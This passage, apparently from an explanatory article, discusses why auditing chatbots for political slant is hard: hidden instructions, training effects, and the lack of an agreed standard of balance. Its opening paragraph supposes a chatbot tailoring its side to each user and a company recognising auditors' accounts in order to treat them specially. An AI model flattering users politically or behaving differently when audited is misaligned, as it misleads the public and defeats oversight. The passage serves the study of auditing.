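A change that made a chatbot choose its side to suit each user would be harder to find, because auditors would need accounts with different political histories. They would also have to test the same version that the public uses. Anthropic objected to the October audit on this point. A company that could recognise the auditors' accounts might also give them special treatment.

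Even a clear change in a chatbot's answers wouldn't show what caused it. A chatbot might start to mention basic income because of a secret instruction, a new model, or a week of news about the subject. Access to the system prompt would help auditors tell these causes apart, but not if the slant came from training. Comparing answers over time also can't reveal a slant that was there from the start. To detect one, auditors need a standard of balance, and people on opposite sides of an issue may not agree on one.
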